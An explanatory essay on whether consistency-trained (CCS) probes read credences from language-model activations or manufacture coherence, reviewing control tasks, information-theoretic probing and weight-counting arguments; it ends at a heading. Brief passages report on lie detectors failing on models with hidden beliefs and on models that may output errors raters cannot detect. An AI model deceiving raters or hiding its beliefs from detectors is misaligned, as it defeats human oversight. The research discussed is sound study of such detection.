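# Whether consistency-trained probes find credences in a model's activations or create the coherence themselves

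## What is a consistency-trained probe, and what would it mean for it to find a credence?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A probe is a much smaller model that researchers train on the network's internal states to find out whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence is true. Most probes learn from examples that people have labelled, but a consistency-trained probe learns from unlabelled pairs of opposite statements. Training pushes it towards giving the two statements probabilities that sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), as a way to recover the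 knowledge in a language model without relying on its outputs.

A consistency-trained probe might give 0.93 to "Grass is green" and 0.07 to "Grass is not green". These numbers sum to one because training adjusted the probe until they did, so their sum is poor evidence that anything inside the model was already coherent in this way. People still take numbers like the 0.93 as the model's own degree of belief. For example, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) treats the output of a CCS probe as the model's internal estimate of a proposition's truth. It is an open question how much of the 0.93 comes from the model and how much from the probe.

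### Activations, probes and credences

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token (a word or a piece of one). That list is the activation at that layer and position. Later layers work from these activations, so if the model computes along the way that a statement is false, the activations ought to carry some trace of it.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a total of −2.2 gives 0.1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the output depends on how far along that direction an activation lies and on how large the weights are. If the constant is zero, doubling every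 weight changes an output of 0.9 to 0.99 but leaves every yes-or-no verdict the same. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that the size of the weights alone determines a linear CCS probe's confidence, which is a reason to doubt that the output can be read as a degree of belief.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow means that rain seems more likely than not, but a dry day wouldn't be very surprising. Credences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of probability. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define a list of credences as coherent if some single probability distribution assigns exactly those numbers to those events. In their weather example, the credences in "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the credence in "rainy". Someone who gives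 0.8 to warm, 0.7 to rainy and only 0.3 to both together is also incoherent, because the probability of "warm or rainy" would have to be 1.2, and no probability can exceed 1. For a statement and its negation, coherence only requires that the two credences sum to 1.

Coherence is a weak requirement, since a person who assigns probability 1 to "the moon is made of cheese" and 0 to its negation is coherent on that pair. So a probe that has found a credence must do more than produce coherent output. The model must have a degree of belief, and the probe's output must change with it.

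Whether language models have credences is disputed, though recent work makes the idea easier to take seriously. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a model's belief about a case as a hidden quantity and infers it from many of the model's responses. For the best models, asking directly for a probability just once recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the inferred belief, which was itself much less related to what the models did. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports experiments that an automated research platform from the interpretability company Goodfire ran with human feedback. Small probes on a forecasting model's activations recovered a well-calibrated confidence signal (one where events given 70% happen about 70% of the time), and the probability the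 model stated in words distorted that signal. The two papers differ on how far to trust a stated probability, but both make it plausible that capable models hold something like a credence for a probe to find, though neither result is about CCS.

### Why anyone would train without labels

The usual way to build a truth probe is to train it to predict whether people have labelled statements true or false. These labels reflect what the labeller believes, so if the model has picked up a common misconception or worked out something the labeller does not know, a probe that fits the labels well has learned the labeller's opinions instead of the model's. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), who became the main critics of consistency training, accept this part of the case for it in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They write that supervising on what a model knows, as opposed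 to what people think it knows, is not currently a well-defined procedure, and that it gets harder still for systems that know things people do not.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, shows how much work it takes even to approximate such labels. He built 13 models whose hidden beliefs he could verify in their written reasoning, and tested lie detectors on them. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

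Burns and colleagues were also thinking about the future. A model that learns to imitate people will reproduce their errors, and a model that learns to please human raters may output errors that the raters cannot detect. Labels from the same people would not fix either problem. Anthropic has since given much the same reason for a quite different method that also avoids human labels, which fine-tunes a model on labels that the model itself produced. Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, which holds whoever is right.

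### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

A contrast pair is a yes-or-no question written out twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activation at the last token of each, from one chosen layer.

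The two texts in a pair differ in whether they end in "Yes" or "No" and in whether they are true. The first difference is far easier to detect, and the method would fail if it were not removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that along some direction the texts ending in "Yes" are around 5 and those ending in "No" are around −5, and that truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. Then "Are cats mammals? Yes" is at 6 and its partner is at −6. For "Is 22+59=237?", where the right answer is no, the "Yes" text is at 4 and the "No" text is at −4. A sigmoid on these raw values gives 0.998 and 0.002 for the cat question, and 0.98 and 0.02 for the sum. The probabilities in each pair are close to 0 and 1 and sum to one, even though the probe answers "Yes" to every question.

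Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two halves separately. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations. They also rescale the numbers, which they found inessential. In the invented case the averages are 5 and −5, so the cat pair becomes (1, −1) and the sum becomes (−1, 1). A probe with a weight of 2.2 now outputs (0.9, 0.1) for the cats and (0.1, 0.9) for the sum, both correct. However, the subtraction removes only what texts with the same answer have in common. Any signal that depends on the combination of question and answer word remains, such as whether the answer is true or whether it agrees with somebody's opinion.

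Next comes the training. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, has two terms for each pair:

- the consistency term, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²
- the confidence term, the square of whichever of p⁺ and p⁻ is smaller

Training minimises the sum of the two terms, averaged over all the pairs. The confidence term is needed because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input satisfies the first term perfectly but gives no information. The table shows how the terms work for three pairs of outputs. Its last column gives the method's final answer to the question, which is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

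| Outputs (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Reported probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 |

Training aims for the first pair, (0.9, 0.1), but the mirror image (0.1, 0.9) has the same loss, so nothing in the objective fixes which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways round and kept the better accuracy, so no test set could score below 50%. They also sketched a way to settle the direction without labels, by checking which side a conjunction of a true and a false statement falls on. In practice people use a few labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when models make things up, still includes CCS as a baseline and uses its training labels only to orient the score. The pair (0.1, 0.1)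 is exactly as incoherent as (0.9, 0.9) but has a loss of only 0.65, because the confidence term rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues later made the term symmetric.

In the last column, the even-handed pair (0.5, 0.5) and the contradictory pair (0.9, 0.9) both become 0.5, so we can't tell from the reported number which pair the probe produced. Averaging also guarantees coherence, because the reported probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to one for any probe, even a random one. Hess and Levine show that the consistency term equals the distance, in a suitable squared measure, from the probe's two outputs to the nearest coherent pair, and a line of algebra confirms that this nearest pair is the averaged one. To find out how coherent a probe is, we have to look at p⁺ and p⁻ before averaging.

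The confidence term, which Burns and colleagues added to rule out a trivial solution, contributes more to CCS's performance than the consistency term that gives the method its name. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b, a small open model from Meta, with one term or the other removed. On five datasets where full CCS scored between 87% and 100%, the confidence term alone scored between 81% and 100%, and the consistency term alone scored between 60% and 70%. Their explanation is that a probe can satisfy the consistency term by choosing a direction along which the activations hardly vary, so that its outputs all sit near 0.5 and sum to about one whatever the inputs are. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in a set of contrast pairs the difference between the two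 answers is often one of those.

Training starts from random weights, and Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The starting weights can affect the probe's accuracy. Over 30 random starts, Schouten and Bloem got the same accuracy nearly every time on simple factual datasets, but on a set of statements about textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

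### The original claim and its results

CCS rests on the claim that a model's representation of truth must be consistent across negation, a property that Burns and colleagues say "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If so, a search for directions with this property should mostly find directions that represent truth. Farquhar and colleagues restate the hypothesis as the claim that if a model represents knowledge, it probably does so as credences that follow the laws of probability.

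Daniel Filan made a decent argument for expecting a truth feature when he interviewed Vikrant Varma, one of Farquhar's co-authors. A sentence is mostly its content, and tracking whether that content is true helps a model predict text, because a speaker who is wrong about cats may be about to get more things wrong. Varma agreed that truth might well be the strongest signal in simple statements, but disputed that it stays the strongest once a text involves people with views of their own. The claim that few other features would score well on the consistency loss is weaker, since Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a perfect loss.

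Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, commonsense reasoning and questions about a passage. They trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They compared CCS with the model's zero-shot answers, taking whichever answer the model gave the higher probability after an adjustment that made it choose the two answers equally often. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the zero-shot answers 67.2%. Logistic regression, a linear probe trained with the labels that CCS does without, reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

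In 2022 it was striking that unlabelled activations could yield such answers at all. But the average four-point margin over the models' own answers depends heavily on Google's T5, which gained 12.7 points. The open model GPT-J gained 5.7, two others gained about two points each, and RoBERTa lost about two. Without T5, the average gain is under two points. Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency term, which split the differences between paired activations along the direction in which they vary most, and it scored 70.1%. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from writing the questions as contrast pairs.

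Other results test more directly whether CCS does more than copy the model's output. A prefix of absurd questions and answers (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon) cut the zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seems to have kept tracking what the model knows while the output got worse, but Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the strangeness of the input may explain the drop. The evidence is clearer for a model trained only to fill in masked words. They placed the answer word in the middle of the text so that the output at the end carried little information, and CCS scored 93.7% while the outputs scored 71.6%. Probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the datasets, as good as probes trained on each dataset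 separately.

All of these figures are accuracies, so they depend only on which side of 0.5 each answer fell, not on how far from 0.5 it was. The 2022 results therefore don't test the probabilities themselves, whatever they show about truth. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities among the improvements still to make.

### Three explanations of a coherent probe

Suppose a probe reliably gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.1 to its negation. It may be reading a credence, so that its output tracks the model's degree of belief. It may be reading another feature, a real property of the activations that also flips between the statement and its negation. Or it may be fitting, with the coherence coming from the probe's own parameters. The common question of whether a probe discovered or constructed its numbers leaves out the second case, in which the probe discovers something real that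 is not a belief of the model's.

If a probe reads a model's credences, it should get questions wrong when the model holds a misconception about them, so a probe more accurate than the model's own knowledge allows would be suspect. Its output should stay stable when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. It should also satisfy laws of probability that it wasn't trained on, such as those relating the probabilities of two statements to the probability of their conjunction. When it outputs 0.9, other measures of the model's confidence should also be high.

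A probe that reads some other feature is hard to distinguish from one that finds a credence, because the two would behave in several of the same ways. Varma's example is a contested political claim. A model predicting what comes next may represent both whether the claim is true and whether a Republican would endorse it, and both representations flip between "Yes" and "No". A Republican's opinions may even respect conjunctions. A probe that reads those opinions will be coherent on new questions, will come out much the same from different random starts, and will score well on any dataset where Republicans happen to be right. Detecting the error requires test cases built so that the Republican's opinion differs from the model's own belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues more generally that coherence alone cannot identify a belief, because many structures in a model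 should satisfy it. The paper also requires accuracy, evidence that the model uses the representation, and uniformity, meaning that the same representation serves across different domains.

Fitting makes the most distinctive predictions. If it produces the coherence, the coherence should survive when the activations hold nothing relevant, as on a control task, where researchers assign the answers at random. It should also grow with the probe's capacity, the range of labellings that the probe can fit to the same activations. Even a linear probe has a wide range when there are fewer training examples than numbers in an activation, a situation that *Truth-value judgment in language models* calls quite common. Probes from different random starts should disagree about individual questions, and coherence should weaken on pairs that the probe has never seen. The exception is the lazy probe that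 Schouten and Bloem describe, whose outputs all sit near 0.5. Its choice of direction makes it coherent on every pair, including new ones.

The 2022 results are evidence against fitting as the explanation for the probe's accuracy, since a probe that had only fitted its training pairs would score around 50% on new questions and below 71.8% on new tasks. They are much weaker evidence about whether the probe reads a credence or something closely related to one. More than one explanation can also apply to the same probe. The direction may come from the model while the size of the weights comes from training, which favours large weights. The probe would then be reading a "Yes" from the model and adding the 0.9 itself.

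## Can a probe learn the answer instead of reading it from the activations?

The worry that a probe supplies part of its own answer predates consistency training. In the late 2010s, researchers trained probes to predict grammatical properties from a language model's activations, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb. Many people took the probes' high accuracy as evidence that the model had learned grammar by itself, but the probes could have learned it from the thousands of labeled sentences they were trained on. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) set out to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

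They reason that if the activations for a sentence are a lossless encoding, meaning that one could in principle recover the exact sentence from them, then anything one can work out from the sentence, one can also work out from the activations. So "a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task" on top of them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the work, compares the model to a camera. Someone can train a classifier to recognise dogs in a camera's pictures, but nobody would conclude that the camera had learned to recognise dogs.

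The blog post also gives a toy example of this problem. A language has three parts of speech, but a model's activations separate words into only two groups, so the model doesn't distinguish two of the three parts. If the activations also reveal which word is present, a probe can memorise each word's part of speech from its training labels. It then scores perfectly on a distinction the model doesn't make, because it learned from the labels how to combine information that was in the activations.

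### Random tags that only the probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which people have labeled each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. To build a control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to how often the real tags occur, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence.

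ELMo can't have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after its training. A probe can learn them, because each word has the same tag every time it appears. The probe has to identify the word from the activation and apply the tag that went with it in training. It can do no better than chance on words that never appeared in training, which limits its accuracy.

Each word has to keep its tag, because if every occurrence got a fresh random tag, there would be nothing to learn and any probe would do no better than chance on new text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends control tasks but describes them only as random labels on inputs. If a control followed that description literally, almost any probe would look good by comparison on new examples.

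Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows Hewitt and Liang's results for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo's first layer. A hidden layer is a set of numbers computed between the activation and the output, which lets a probe combine features in ways a weighted sum can't.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
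| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With the default settings, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising, and the 0.1 points may well come from memorising too. The linear probe also learned most of an arbitrary mapping from words to tags, and Hewitt and Liang say that linear probes have a significant capacity for memorisation.

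They also found that the probe with a hidden layer was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but often marked singular names ending in -s, such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They guess that it had the capacity to detect "proper name" and "looks plural" separately and combine them. If so, the probe itself constructed "plural proper name" from two features that ELMo did represent.

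The results were less clear on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control assigned each distinct word one of three fixed behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix of weights, had a selectivity of 6.6 but got only 89.0% of the real dependencies right. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler probe may be unable to extract some syntactic information, and that a researcher might therefore reasonably choose the less selective one.

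The claim that only the probe can learn a control task needs a qualification, because the probe still relies on the activations to identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised model. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the linear probe's accuracy on random tags, calculated as its accuracy on the real task minus its selectivity, was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second, and 75.7% on a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

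Selectivity is useful when comparing layers. The linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), as earlier studies had also found, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). So the first layer's small lead may only mean that word identity is easier to read from it. According to the blog post, this reopens the question of which layer represents grammar better but does not settle it.

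### Limiting what the probe can do

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of restricting a probe. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best for tagging and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked, especially on the dependency task, where it raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. Training on about a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences helped with tagging, presumably because a probe can learn a general rule from a few examples but can memorise a word's tag only if the word is in its training data. On the dependency task, training on less data lowered accuracy too much.

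Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it did not reliably help. It made hidden-layer probes slightly less selective on tagging, although it raised the selectivity of the linear probe and increased the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early also made little difference on tagging, though it improved the hidden-layer probes on dependencies. Both techniques probably did poorly because they are meant to stop a model from doing well on its training data and badly on new data, while a probe that has memorised a tag for each word also does well on new sentences that use the same words.

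CCS normally uses a linear probe, but these results don't show that such a probe can't learn the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned from around 950,000 labelled words, with 1,024 numbers in each activation, whereas CCS probes often train on fewer pairs than an activation has numbers. This gives a probe more freedom to fit its training data, which selectivity doesn't directly measure because Hewitt and Liang calculated it on new text. Cutting the training data made their probes look more selective on that text, even though a smaller training set is easier for any probe to fit.

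### If the information is there, why not use the best probe?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a simple probe is better than a complex one. They start from what probing is for. If the aim is to find out how much information the activations carry about some property, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

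I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property, R is the activation, H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once the activation is known. H(T | R) can't be computed directly, but a probe's average loss on new examples, in bits, gives an upper bound on it, because an imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary. In the English data, the part-of-speech tags carry 3.61 bits of uncertainty, and the best probe on BERT, a language model from Google, left 0.23 bits. The activations therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A weaker probe would have left more uncertainty and led to an underestimate of that information.

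On this account, a researcher should always use the best-performing probe, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", since a probe can learn a task from activations only if the information is in them. They also object to the control task, because its best solution is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they ask why probes should be penalised for memorising when learning a language involves so much of it. On the plural names, they answer that the more complex probe was more accurate overall, so the way to fix misleading errors is to use a better probe.

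Pimentel and colleagues conclude from this argument that we would learn about English from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, and if no two sentences produce identical activations, which is a mild assumption, it doesn't lose any either. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the bare sentence. To get a more informative number, the researchers compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For part-of-speech tags, BERT was ahead in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, it was ahead in all of them, by at most 12%. Some of the tagging differences were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity and shows how much the estimates depend on what a probe manages to learn from limited data.

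This consequence is worse for probes of belief than for probes of grammar. Whether "The 1,000th prime number is 7,919" is true depends only on the statement, so activations that preserve the statement contain, in this sense, complete information about whether it is true, even if the network is untrained. Nobody would say that an untrained network has a credence about primes. So people can't mean mutual information when they say that a belief is in the activations, and the sensible alternative is how easily a probe can extract the answer. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this alternative, which they call ease of extraction, but say that it is hard to define and suggest that future work pursue it. The probe's capacity matters again under this alternative.

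Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original dichotomy. They write a probe's expected loss as the uncertainty in the labels, minus the information in the activations, plus a term for how badly the probe fits the true relation between the two. They take this to mean that a low loss can come either from rich activations or from a probe that has learned the task. The algebra is right, but it supports them less than they suggest, because the misfit term can't be negative. Even a perfectly fitted probe can't get a lower loss than the information in the activations allows. The algebra does show that two layers with equal information can give different losses because one is easier to fit.

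Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that Hewitt and Liang's control and Pimentel and colleagues' baseline are equivalent ways of choosing a probe and agree closely in practice. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz consider these correlations high because those between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion were about as low. It seems more natural to conclude that all these scores are noisy.

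### Charging the probe for its own complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also used information theory but measured a different quantity, which gave ease of extraction a definition. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps, because a label to which the probe gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the description length counts the bits for both the labels and the probe.

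"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" computes, in two ways, how many bits it takes to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The variational code explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and weights that need little precision take fewer bits. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, sender and receiver train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next 0.1%. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat with growing blocks until all the labels are sent. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe becomes accurate early and the later blocks take few bits. If the probe has to memorise the labels, every new word takes more bits.

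Voita and Titov ran this on Hewitt and Liang's tagging and control tasks, with the same kind of probe that had shown low selectivity, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 means ELMo's word vectors before any context is added. The lengths are for the online code. Sending the tags without a probe would take roughly 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Description length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
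|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense, since a word's vector determines its random tag, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. Accuracy alone would suggest that the word vectors encode random tags better than grammar. Description length ranks the two correctly, because the probe needed more bits to memorise the random tags. Voita and Titov write that the codes for the random tags are at least twice as long as those for the real tags, but the ratio is about 1.7 at layer 0. It is about 5.4 and 6.2 at the other two layers.

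The result also held up when they varied the probe. In ten settings at layer 0, description length always ranked the real and random tasks correctly, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight. The variational code prunes units the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, against 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had found by hand that small probes were enough for the real task, and here pruning during training gave the same result.

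With description length, a researcher no longer has to decide in advance how simple a probe should be, and memorising is allowed but makes the description longer. This also answers much of Pimentel and colleagues' objection while keeping Hewitt and Liang's main point, that accuracy alone doesn't tell us how much the probe contributed. But *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that both mutual information and description length, as people estimate them, depend on the size of the dataset. A verdict on which activations are better may therefore change when more data arrives.

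### What a control has to randomise

Researchers still use control tasks, but recent work shows that a control catches only the shortcut it was built for. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, probed six open models for the answers to simple tasks. When the task was to name an object's colour, six probes put the right answer among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time, but the control showed that all six were false positives that relied on how common each answer was. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe on a model's reasoning steps could have learned only how often each step leads to success. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same step, which kept each step's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control.

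Selectivity can also mislead when the control doesn't fit the data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't apply when the test words never occur in training, because a probe can't have memorised them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) ran the control in such a case, with word sequences that differed between training and test. The control probes scored below zero, which is worse than predicting the average, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's own score. In the same paper, selectivity was negative for two properties of sentence structure because word identity was easier to decode than the true labels.

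### Probes without labels

The probes discussed so far are all supervised. They learn a task from labels, and their accuracy on new examples shows whether they learned it. A consistency-trained probe has no labels, so it can't memorise answers, which was Hewitt and Liang's main worry, and a labeller's knowledge can't enter the probe that way.

A consistency-trained probe may need far less capacity to give coherent outputs on pairs that contain nothing relevant than a supervised probe needs to fit a control task. The supervised probe has to reproduce one particular set of random answers, while the consistency-trained probe can satisfy its objective with any answers that are opposite for the two halves of each pair. Consistency training also has no labels to scramble, so a control for it has to randomise something else.

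Hewitt and Liang's probes were also judged differently from consistency-trained probes. They had to match tags that people had assigned to sentences outside the training set, and they could fail. People often judge a consistency-trained probe partly by its coherence, which the training loss rewarded, and the lazy probe that Schouten and Bloem describe would pass that test even on new pairs.

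## How much coherence can a probe produce on its own?

A CCS probe often has more weights than training pairs, and it can then usually give coherent outputs on those pairs whatever the activations contain. If some inconsistency remains, simple arithmetic on the outputs can remove it.

### Fitting any credences to a few pairs

The sigmoid turns a probe's total z into a probability p. Inverting it gives z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p, which is 2.2 for a probability of 0.9, −0.85 for 0.3 and 0 for 0.5. For the probe to output a chosen credence for an activation, the weighted sum of that activation's entries must equal the log-odds of that credence. This is one linear equation in the unknown weights.

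Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has only two entries. It is (1, 2) for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and (3, 1) for "Are cats mammals? No". Leaving out the constant, the log-odds are w₁ + 2w₂ for the first text and 3w₁ + w₂ for the second. Two equations with two unknowns have a solution here for any log-odds we like:

| Chosen credences ("Yes", "No") | Log-odds | Weights (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|
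| (0.9, 0.1) | 2.2, −2.2 | −1.32, 1.76 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | −0.85, 0.85 | 0.51, −0.68 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 2.2, 2.2 | 0.44, 0.88 |

The activations are the same in every row, so the differences between the credences come entirely from the weights.

The same holds for larger sets. The 2n activations from n contrast pairs give 2n equations. If each activation has d numbers, the probe has d weights and can generally match any 2n log-odds as long as 2n is at most d. The exception is when one activation is an exact weighted sum of the others, which is unlikely in real data. But if two activations are nearly identical, the probe needs very large weights to give them different credences.

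CCS also centres the "Yes" and "No" activations separately. Each centred set averages to zero, so the probe's weighted sums do too, and its average log-odds on each set must equal its constant. Centring therefore adds only one condition, that the two sets have the same average log-odds. If the outputs are also exactly coherent, each "No" text has the opposite log-odds to its partner, so the two averages must be opposite as well as equal, and both are zero.

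A second invented case shows how little this rules out. The "Yes" activations are (4, 1) for the cats question and (2, 1) for "Is 22+59=237?", and the "No" activations are (1, 5) and (1, 3). Subtracting each group's average leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for the "Yes" texts and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the "No" texts. With weights of (2.2, −2.2), the probe's "Yes" and "No" probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for the cats question and (0.1, 0.9) for the sum, both right. Weights of (−2.2, 2.2) get both questions wrong and have exactly the same loss. Weights of (0.85, −0.85) give (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which are also coherent. The probe can't lean the same way on both questions and stay coherent.

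The condition on the averages doesn't depend on which answers are right. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that both answers were correct equally often. If a probe is equally confident in every answer, the right answers then satisfy the condition, but so does any other set of answers that is half "Yes". For 64 questions there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ such sets, and a linear probe on activations of 126 numbers or more can generally produce any of them coherently.

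A probe needs even less capacity to reach a near-zero CCS loss. Adding the two centred activations in each pair gives n sums. If the probe's weights have a zero dot product with every sum, the two halves of each pair get opposite log-odds. Nonzero weights like this exist whenever d is at least n. Multiplying them by a large number pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 while keeping them coherent, so the loss approaches zero. For 64 pairs, 64 weights are enough, although a probe that small can't fit an arbitrary set of answers.

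All this applies only to the training pairs. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on small samples with a single wording, 64 or 8 pairs were often enough for good accuracy on new questions, and sometimes even one pair was, though the results varied a lot between datasets. With 64 pairs, the probe could have reached a very low loss with nonsense answers, yet it often found useful ones. Burns and colleagues take this as evidence that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find. Counting weights doesn't refute that, since it shows only that a low training loss and coherent training outputs are no evidence of a credence.

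One response is to require more kinds of coherence. Hess and Levine propose training on sets of related events, so that the probe's outputs would also have to satisfy rules such as P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). But extra rules limit a linear probe's outputs on its training set only when there are more activations than weights. For example, 500 topics with four statements each (A, B, A and B, A or B) give 2,000 activations, and a probe with 3,000 weights can still assign them any credences, including coherent ones.

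A probe can also become more coherent just by becoming more confident. Hess and Levine consider a probe whose log-odds for a statement and its negation are correct on average but contain independent noise. The sigmoid is steep around an output of 0.5 and flat near 0 and 1, so the same noise moves an output of 0.95 much less than an output of 0.5. If the noise has a small variance S², the average consistency term is about 2S²p²(1 − p)², which is 28 times smaller at p = 0.95 than at p = 0.5. The measured incoherence can therefore fall even if the model is no more confident in its answers.

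### Coherence by arithmetic

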